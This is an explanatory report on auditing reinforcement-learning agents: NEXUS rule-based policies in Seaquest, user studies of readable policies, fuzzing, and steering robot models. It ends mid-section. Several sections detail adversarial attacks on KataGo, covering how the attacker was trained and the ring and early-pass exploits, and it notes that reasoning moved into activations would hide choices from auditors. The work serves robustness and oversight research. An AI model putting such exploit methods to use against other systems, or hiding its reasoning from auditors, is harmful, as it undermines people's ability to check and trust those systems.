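The researchers were also trying to control the network, which is different from explaining it. If a code sends the robot to blue, that shows the network can produce this behaviour, but not whether or why the robot would go to blue without the code. To learn that, an auditor would have to predict the network's behaviour in ordinary runs and check the predictions on new ones.

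Internal reinforcement learning could make an agent easier to audit in one respect, because all the high-level choices pass through one place. An auditor with access to the codes could log every choice and when it was made. However, each entry would be eight unlabeled numbers. The new policy can also choose codes that never appeared in the recordings, and the decoder will turn any of them into a matrix. Labels assigned before the reinforcement learning may therefore not cover what the agent does afterwards.

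Kobayashi and colleagues suggest applying the method to reasoning in language models. These models now write out at least some of their reasoning as text that an auditor can read. Training on internal codes would move some choices out of the text and into the activations, so an auditor who could see only inputs and outputs would have less evidence.

### Evidence from larger models

The team leaves larger models to future work, and no one appears to have published a test of the metacontroller on one. Two studies from 2026 address parts of the question.

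*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) divides the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, into phases of reasoning. It compares its method with a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. On one sample of text, the new method's phases lasted 7.3 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Groups built from the sparse autoencoder's features lasted less than 3 tokens, and its most active feature changed at 58% of tokens. This suggests that a tool that examines each token separately is poorly suited to finding lasting subgoals. But longer phases aren't necessarily more accurate, since a method that never switched phases would have the longest ones, and the true boundaries are unknown here.

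*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies a model's behaviour rather than its activations. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to combine several steps into one. Training had required two of these combinations, and the model applied them correctly in every test circuit where they were checked (20 for one and 22 for the other), even though the variables had different names. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a language model reusable skills that nobody demonstrated to it. The researchers checked the steps that the model wrote in its answers, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could have found these skills from the activations alone.

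## A Seaquest player with its top level written as rules

To avoid skills that overlap or collapse, a designer can decide in advance what each skill is for and write a short program that switches between them. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) built agents this way for several games, including the Atari game Seaquest, and called the design NEXUS. In the rule-based version, anyone can read the rules to see why the agent picks a skill. But each skill is a neural network and may not do what its name suggests.

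Earlier work has also used hierarchies to make agents readable. In his survey, Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, only 12 of which focus on interpretability.

### Named skills under a short program

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers and brings them to the surface before the oxygen runs out. Sharks and enemy submarines attack. Shooting them earns points, so agents trained on the score tend to shoot and neglect the divers.

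A NEXUS agent for Seaquest has three skills. Each is a small network with its own reward:

| Skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| Surface | 0.1 when the oxygen refills |
| Fight | 1 when the score rises, −1 for losing a life |
| Rescue | paid when the count of collected divers rises |

All three skills learn from the same play, whichever one is active. If the submarine refills its oxygen while "fight" is active, the "surface" skill still learns from it.

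The meta-policy picks a skill again at every step, so a skill can lose control at any time. In the version made only of rules, it works as follows:

1. If the oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue.
4. Otherwise, fight.

"Low" means an oxygen level below 10, and "close" means within 40 pixels.

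Suppose the oxygen level is 30, the submarine has three divers on board, a shark is 25 pixels away and a fourth diver is within reach. Rule 1 doesn't apply, but rule 2 does, so the agent fights the shark. If the shark swims away, rule 3 applies and the agent goes to pick up the diver. If the oxygen drops to 9, the agent surfaces, even if the shark is beside it.

### Three versions of the meta-policy

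Emunds and colleagues compared the rule-based version with two others. In the neural version, a network estimates the future score for each skill, and the agent picks the skill with the highest estimate. In the hybrid version, rules first decide which skills are allowed, then a network picks the best of those.

In the situation with the shark, suppose the network's estimates are 14 for surfacing, 12 for rescuing and 9 for fighting. These numbers are invented, but they show how the three versions can differ:

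| Version | Choice | What an auditor can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | Surface, the highest estimate | Which skill is active, but not why |
| Rules only | Fight, because the shark is close | The exact rule that picked the skill |
| Hybrid | Rescue, because the rules exclude surfacing | Why surfacing was excluded, but not why rescuing beat fighting |

In the hybrid version, the agent may always fight, but it may rescue only if a diver is available and surface only if the oxygen is low or it has all the divers. The rules can prevent the agent from surfacing too early, but they can't make it surface when the oxygen runs low.

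The hybrid agent surfaced in only 70% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. In the other 30%, it did something else even though its oxygen was low or it had all the divers. The rescue skill was active in 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it, so the rules must have allowed rescuing in about two thirds of all steps. Since fighting is always allowed, the network made the final choice in at least that share of steps.

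When Emunds and colleagues replaced those choices with random picks among the allowed skills, the agent played considerably worse, especially in Seaquest. An auditor who read only the hybrid's rules would therefore miss an important part of the policy.

### Rules for skills and rules for actions

Other researchers have written rules that choose single actions. One such method is NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) presented in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. It works in four steps:

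1. Turn the list of objects into facts with probabilities, such as a 0.3 probability that an enemy is close.
2. Search for rules, with a trained network as a guide. The search starts from simple rules, adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules whose actions best match the network's.
3. Give the rules weights and adjust these by playing the game.
4. To choose an action, evaluate all the rules and combine their results into a probability for each action.

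One of the resulting rules makes an agent go right if it has no key and the key is to its right. People can also edit such rules. In a game where a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones, Delfosse and colleagues replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour", and the agent could then play a colour-based version without retraining.

However, the policy depends on the weights of the rules as well as their text. In Loot, a game with keys and chests, an agent with learned weights had an average return of 5.66. With the same rules but all weights set to 1, the average return was 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57).

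Emunds and colleagues compared the complexity of a NUDGE policy for Seaquest with that of their own rules:

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, hybrid | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The average for NUDGE is based on the assumption that a reader checks the rules from top to bottom. Reaching the first rule takes one check and reaching the last takes 46. The total for all 16 rules is 377 checks, so the average is 377 ÷ 16 = 23.56.

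This is only a rough measure. NUDGE doesn't stop at the first rule that applies, so a person would have to consider all 46 conditions and the weights to work out its action. On the other hand, the calculation counts every condition of each rejected rule, although one false condition is enough to reject it. If every rejected rule failed at its first condition, the average would be 10.4. Both averages also treat all outcomes as equally common.

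The NEXUS figures also leave out the neural skills, a bigger problem that Emunds and colleagues acknowledge. The NUDGE rules select an action, such as firing to the left, while the NEXUS rules select only a skill, such as "fight", which a neural network carries out. Writing out every operation, as Kohler and colleagues did for other policies, would include NEXUS's three networks and probably make the agent much longer than NUDGE's 16 rules. The comparison is still useful for someone who only wants to know why the agent switched from rescuing to fighting.

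### Scores and simplified games

Emunds and colleagues trained their agents six times on each game. Besides the score, they measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals, using the number of divers collected in Seaquest and how much of the level the agent completed in Kangaroo. They also tested the agents on versions without enemies or other threats, which the agents had not seen in training.

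The table includes PPO and PQN, which are conventional methods, and BlendRL, which combines NUDGE-like rules with a neural policy. Completion above 100% presumably means the agent continued into the next level.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Divers without enemies | Kangaroo level completed | Completed without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
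| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, hybrid | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

On ordinary Seaquest, all three NEXUS versions scored higher than the conventional agents. The three versions' scores are too close to rank, since the hybrid's score varied by about 1,000 points between runs.

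The versions differed much more without enemies. The rules-only agent collected more than three times as many divers as before, probably because rule 2 no longer interrupted its rescues. The neural version scored zero in every run, like the conventional agents, so stated skills were not enough to make an agent robust in Seaquest.

Rules did not always help. In Kangaroo, the rules-only agent completed 84% of the ordinary level but only 52% without threats. Emunds and colleagues describe the losses in Kangaroo as small, but that description fits the hybrid agent better. Without threats, the rules can choose only between climbing and collecting fruit. The problem must lie in how the networks for those two skills behave in the changed game or in how the rules divide the time between them. An auditor could investigate this with a log of the active skills, which a conventional network doesn't provide.

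NUDGE and BlendRL both got further than NEXUS in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute both methods' strong results on simplified games to detailed, handwritten logic. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that an auditor can sometimes keep action-level rules and still get a capable agent.

The researchers also tested NEXUS on Crafter, a survival game with elements of Minecraft and NetHack. All versions of NEXUS learned the five chosen skills, while PQN learned only some of them. When the game no longer required drinking, every version did at least as well as before.

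A further experiment on Seaquest and Kangaroo trained a single network on the skill rewards, with the rules selecting which reward applied at each step. This network did far worse than NEXUS, so both the separate networks and the rewards seem to matter.

### What people had to supply

The agents received the positions of all objects directly. To imitate a faulty detector, Emunds and colleagues removed objects from this input 10% of the time and added errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. In Seaquest, all agents did much worse if they encountered these errors only after training, but the NEXUS agents did only slightly worse if they had also trained with them. In Kangaroo, the errors unexpectedly improved performance.

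The designers also needed to know what the game requires. Emunds and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the game's manual and asked it for skills, rewards and rules, then had to correct the results. For Seaquest, the model's rules prioritized avoiding nearby threats over surfacing, even when oxygen was low. Its code also calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number in the water, so it would have counted six on board whenever there were none in the water.

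The researchers removed one of the four proposed skills, changed the rewards, set the thresholds and reordered the rules. For Crafter, they wrote the rewards themselves. These mistakes could be found because the code was readable, but only if someone checked it.

### Checking a skill against its name

The fight skill's name can mislead. The skill earns a reward whenever the score rises, and the score rises for delivering divers as well as for shooting enemies. The rules-only agent scored more than 9,000 points in the game without enemies, and those points must have come from the divers. A network that learned to deliver divers would therefore earn part of the fight skill's reward, though the paper doesn't report that this happened.

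GPT-4o had proposed rewarding the skill when the number of enemies fell. That reward is closer to the skill's name, but it is also flawed because the number falls when an enemy swims off the screen.

Emunds and colleagues support their claim that the skills are distinct by measuring how much of each skill's reward the agents earned. They report the same figures for PPO and PQN, which have no skills, so the figures must describe each agent's play as a whole. A high surfacing reward shows that the agent refills its oxygen, but not that it does so while the surface skill is active.

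An auditor could test the skills more directly:

- Start from many saved game positions and leave one skill in control each time. Measure how often "surface" reaches the surface and how often "fight" hits an enemy.
- Calculate all three rewards for each of these runs. If the skills are distinct, each should earn more of its own reward than the other skills do.
- Create situations where the name and the reward call for different actions. For example, put a submarine with a full load of divers just below the surface and an enemy further down, then see whether "fight" goes up or down.
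- During ordinary play, flag any period in which "surface" is active but the submarine doesn't rise.

The saved positions should include some where the rules would not normally choose the skill. Agents can reach unusual positions in ordinary play, and the Kangaroo results show that performance can drop when the game changes. These tests are easier to design than tests of an unlabelled code, because the auditor knows what to measure from the skill's stated purpose.

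### Whether readable policies help people predict agents

A short program is useful to an auditor only if people can use it correctly. Like many researchers, Emunds and colleagues assumed this without testing it on users. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that researchers had called decision-tree policies more interpretable without experiments on people.

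The most informative study here is *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021), in which 231 people predicted what a simulated car would do on a motorway. Each person answered four questions after watching a video of the car, then answered them again with an explanation of its policy in the form of a decision tree, a program, a text or a simplified text.

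People with the tree did best overall, getting an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four answers right than people with either text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor test of how well they understand the agent. People with little programming experience, though, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant said the program made them doubt a choice they had already made.

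In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants also predicted an agent's next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct answer were at least four times as high as with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. These explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by human experts.

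Other studies provide weaker evidence:

- *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had 15 people work out a cart-pole agent's actions by hand. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified neural network, and rated both more highly. The study doesn't report how many answers were right.
- *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) found that people using logic programs drawn from neural policies did better than guessing, but it describes this as a minimal experiment and calls for more rigorous ones.
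- *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four kinds of policy was most interpretable. The instructions told them that they did not have to read the policies carefully.

None of these studies appears to have tested an agent with readable rules at the top level and neural skills below. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test format that could suit such an agent, in which people see a game state and a readable policy and work out the agent's next action. For NEXUS, participants should predict both the next skill and where the submarine will go. There are only four rules, so most people could probably predict the skill. Their predictions of the submarine's movements would show how well they can judge what the agent will do from the name of a skill.

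## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a trained opponent

The people in those studies predicted what agents would do in ordinary situations. An auditor may also want to know whether an agent fails badly in some situations, and one way to find such situations is to train an opponent to look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. The opponent they trained loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

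### Training a program to beat one opponent

Like the chess engine Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with a search program. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which usually evaluates one new position. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. This should remove any weakness that is easy to find, because each version of the program plays an opponent that can exploit its mistakes. But self-play corrects only the mistakes that come up in it. To look for others, the researchers trained a second program, the attacker, as follows:

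1. Freeze KataGo, so that it cannot adapt.
2. Start the attacker with random parameters and let it play KataGo. Train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version or give KataGo more search.

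The attacker has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it doesn't need the parameters.

The attacker could have won because it had become the better player, so the researchers tested it against people. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner in more than 2,300 games on a public server. Since KataGo beats strong players, the attacker's wins against it revealed a weakness in KataGo.

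A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule. It got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. This failure depends partly on the scoring rules, because people usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and the computer rules don't allow that. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness.

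### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

The second attacker wins by capturing a group that forms a closed ring:

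1. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. The attacker fills the last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

A Go expert on the team analysed one of these games in detail. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker placed the inner group from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

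### More search, other programs and a human attacker

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not safe:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with 1 billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

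Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later lowered this to 10%, because it used a higher estimate of the computing power for KataGo's training.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

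Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after he studied the attacker's games and used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, a version of KataGo built by other people. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs.

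This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the attacker's own results, since a person can adapt the plan to each program. It also shows that the attacker's strategy was more general than a lucky sequence of moves. Many failures found by automated search are hard to describe, but people could understand this one from the game records and test it elsewhere.

### What the activations explain

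To find out why KataGo misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. One position had a complete ring and the other had a gap in the ring, but the best move and the state of the game were nearly the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later version that had trained on rings. As a control, they made a small change to a position where the ring already had a gap, and these channels no longer stood out. The channels therefore seem to respond to the ring itself.

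But the researchers did not alter these channels to see whether KataGo would then defend the ring, so their result, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the network uses this information. The error may also start earlier, because the original and retrained networks already differed clearly from around layer 21 onward. Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network passes information from stone to stone and doesn't detect when it has gone all the way round a ring. For example, suppose a group has three liberties and the network adds them up along the group. The count would stop at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it can go round again and reach six, then nine, which makes the group look much safer than it is. This would explain the late collapse in KataGo's estimates, but the activation comparisons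 don't test it.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the updated network when the network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. They stopped training because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising.

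A defeat by some opponent is not in itself surprising. Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so every program has weaknesses, and an exact copy of a program would beat it half the time. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask how much computing power an attack needs, how quickly extra search helps the defender, and whether the program makes mistakes that a person would avoid. They tested three defences:

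- **Constructed positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more rings, including some from newly discovered attacks.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** They trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A new architecture.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to see whether convolution caused the weakness.

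New attackers beat all three:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
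| The same program and attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is high mainly because the transformer had little training, so that row is poor evidence that attackers need little training. But it shows that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

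Nearly all the attacks that worked reliably used rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against every variant by capturing the inner group in time. The defended networks had learned to handle particular kinds of ring but did not generalize to others.

In a different kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, the December 2023 network gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. This attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, but won less often when the network searched more.

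The defences still made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Repeated training also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection is difficult, since the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as the defenders over the nine rounds.

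KataGo's developer commented on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI. He doubted that it means much which variant a particular attacker happens to find. If he is right, an auditor shouldn't treat the variants found so far as a complete list of what needs fixing.

A later design that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks is much less vulnerable, but still not robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that an attacking program's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91% with this design, which means the program under attack still loses almost a quarter of these games.

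No one appears to have published a superhuman Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how well later versions would do.

Some recent work aims to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations a policy handles badly, without training an opponent. It keeps a varied collection of these situations and alters them to find more. Software testers have long used a similar technique called fuzzing.

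### Fuzzing agents that have no opponent

A simulated car or robot may not have an opponent, but a tester can still search for starting conditions that make it fail. A typical fuzzer works as follows:

1. Choose a starting condition from a pool, such as a certain road with certain traffic.
2. Mutate it by making small random changes.
3. Run the agent from the new start without interfering.
4. Record any failure. If the run looks promising, for example because the agent nearly failed or did something unusual, add its starting condition to the pool.
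5. Repeat.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five such methods, including one that generates new starts with a diffusion model instead of mutating old ones, with purely random testing. They chose agents that rarely fail:

| Task | What the tests vary | What counts as a failure | Failures in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: a weak car swings its way up a hill | Starting position | Not reaching the top in 200 steps | 1.1% |
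| BipedalWalker: a two-legged robot crosses rough ground | 15 numbers, including the terrain | Falling within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| CARLA: a car drives through a simulated city | 63 settings for the route, weather and traffic | A collision, or not arriving in 200 steps | 7.2% |

Some starting conditions make the task impossible, so failing from them isn't evidence of a flaw in the agent. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start. This avoids false alarms, but it also discards cases where the task was possible but both agents failed. In Go, using Leela Zero as the second agent could discard the relevant positions, because Leela Zero also misjudges rings.

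MDPFuzz, which uses a statistical model to guide its choice of tests, found the most failures across the three tasks. SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous ones, found more varied failures. On simple tasks, random testing beat many of the specialised methods, and Kang and colleagues point out that earlier studies often left it out of their comparisons. Only one number varies in MountainCar, so random tests soon cover the whole range, but guided testing helped more in the complex environments.

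Retraining on the failures made most agents more robust, and varied failures helped the most. Monitors trained on the failures usually recognised dangerous runs with more than 95% accuracy, even when a different fuzzer had found those runs. However, this doesn't show that the monitors would recognise a kind of failure that none of the fuzzers had found.

### Starting with the hardest cases

Many fuzzers use the agent's reward as a guide, on the assumption that a low reward means the agent is close to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this stops working for well-trained agents. In cart-pole, for example, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward can't be used to identify which runs were close to failure.

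Their method, PRT, instead starts with the cases a person judges to be difficult, such as a high initial speed for a spacecraft that has to land, and then spreads the remaining tests evenly. Suppose a test has one setting between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value farthest from all of them is 1, at a distance of 0.3, so PRT would test near there next. After a test at 1, the farthest value is 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. With several settings, PRT fills the gaps one setting at a time.

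This procedure tests the ends of each range early. If the difficult values lie elsewhere, the tester supplies a formula that moves the early tests to those values. The procedure spreads tests evenly because agents sometimes pass a difficult test and fail an easier one.

Lin and colleagues report that PRT took less than half the testing effort of random testing and produced more varied tests. This is compatible with the good results for random testing in the other study, which did not include PRT and measured the number and variety of failures. Lin and colleagues focused on how soon a method finds the first failure.

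PRT's advantage depends on someone knowing which situations are difficult. Wang and colleagues learned that Go programs struggle with rings only after training their attacker, so they could not have prioritized rings for testing. Spreading tests evenly would not have helped much either, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### Found failures and empty searches

A valid failure counts no matter how the search found it. Anyone with the same program and settings can replay the game or rerun the agent from the same starting condition, several times if chance plays a part. The failure disproves any claim that the agent is safe in all such situations. It doesn't show what caused the failure, how often it would occur in ordinary use, or whether another version of the agent shares it.

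A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, though random tests at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, because a program that failed 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). But this limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Rings are rare in ordinary Go games, so an auditor who samples such games could estimate a tiny failure rate, even though an attacker can produce a ring in almost every game.

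A fuzzer or a trained attacker gives no such limit, because it doesn't draw its tests at random. What an empty search shows then depends on the search's power, meaning how likely it is to find a failure that exists. The Go experiments contain several searches that would have misled an auditor:

- The original attacker won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network with search, but won 47% at 4,096 visits after more training.
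- The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits against the program from the nine rounds. The last attacker in the series won 59% against the same program.
- Three of the attackers from earlier rounds did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat. The last attacker later beat those programs too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier training had got stuck.

An auditor whose search finds no failures should therefore report what access the search had to the agent, how much computing power it used, and whether its results were still improving when it stopped. It also helps to run the same search on an agent with a known or planted failure, although a search that finds one kind of failure may miss another. To rule out failures in untested situations, the auditor would need a proof like the one for the toy Pong tree, and no one has such a proof for a network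 that plays Go at this level.

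## Robot policies built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Like the Go programs, these models can do well in ordinary tests and then fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have made robot arms move lower, lift a bowl higher or carry out a different task by editing the models' activations. Interpreting the edited activations is harder, and none of the four studies described here shows that they can be used to predict a failure.

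### Images and words in, movements out

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it to imitate recordings of people operating robots. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) receives the latest images and the instruction and outputs the arm's next movements. A typical movement consists of seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper.

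OpenVLA chooses each of these numbers from 256 possible values, much as a chatbot chooses its next word. In another model, π0.5, a vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network called the action expert uses the result to refine random numbers into a sequence of movements, in ten passes.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured a success rate of about 90% for π0.5. They also cite tests by other researchers in which moving the objects reduced the policy's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. An auditor would want to know whether the policy looks for the object or repeats a movement to the place where the object usually was in training.

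### Naming neurons by their words

Researchers can label a direction inside a chatbot by the words it makes more likely or the text that activates it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain that this is harder with a vision-language-action (VLA) policy because its outputs are small movements, and a recognisable result such as a grasp takes many of them. To test a direction, researchers have to run the robot repeatedly, and even then a changed movement may be noise.

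The first steering results, from 2025, partly avoided this problem by using the vocabulary that a VLA keeps from its earlier training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They treated this vector as the network's final output, which gave a ranking of words for each neuron. They then chose neurons whose top words matched a concept, such as "slow", and held their activations at a constant value while the policy ran.

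One simulation experiment tested OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. Editing "fast" neurons produced hand movements that were 27.73% larger on average than editing "slow" neurons did, although the difference was close to zero in some settings. The figure compares the two edits with each other, not with the unedited policy.

The researchers also tested their edits on a real UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a related model. In the training recordings, a person steered the arm with a joystick so that it carried a toy penguin at different heights and a toy seal at different speeds, but the instructions didn't mention height or speed. The researchers compared each edit with no edit, an edit to random neurons, and an extra word in the instruction, with ten runs for each. The "low" edit gave the lowest paths and the "slow" edit the smallest movements, and both had more effect than the extra words. The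 "high" and "fast" edits made little difference.

In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited policy's movements, while the researchers calculated what each edited policy would have done at every step. The test doesn't show how the arm would behave over a whole run with the "slow" edit. Three of the six neurons in that edit had top words related to "safe" rather than "slow", but smaller movements are not evidence that the policy has a concept of safety.

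### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from recorded activations, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of these features.

Suppose a layer has three activations, (1.28, 1.54, 1.00), and the autoencoder may use two of five features. It scores each feature by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results:

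| Feature | Direction | Score | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | yes |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | yes |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | no |
| D | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.42 | no |
| E | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.03 | no |

The reconstruction is 2 × A + 1 × B = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), which is close to the original. To switch off feature A, researchers can subtract 2 × A from the original activations, which gives (0.08, −0.06, 1.00). This keeps the small part of the original that the reconstruction missed. In the real autoencoders that Grant and colleagues trained, the dictionary has four or eight times as many features as the layer has activations, and each reconstruction uses 64 features.

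A policy can fail when its activations are replaced with reconstructions, even numerically accurate ones. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one OpenVLA layer with reconstructions that captured 99.8% of their variation, and the success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. Small errors can change which of 256 possible action values OpenVLA chooses, and the resulting mistakes accumulate. In the same test on π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

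The dictionary's features have no labels, so to find one for a concept such as "bowl", Grant and colleagues compared each feature's activation in tasks with and without a bowl. They measured the difference in standard deviations and multiplied it by the share of samples in which the feature was active to get a score. For example, a feature with a difference of 2 that is active in half the samples scores 1. They found features for 79 concepts this way.

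Such labels can be wrong because an object and its usual place appear together in training, so a feature labelled "bowl" may respond to a place on the table rather than to the bowl. Even when a label is accurate, the policy may not depend on the feature. In one group of tasks, switching off a feature chosen for its match with a concept left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while switching off one chosen because it tracked the arm's movements lowered success by 14 percentage points.

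### Moving activations from one task to another

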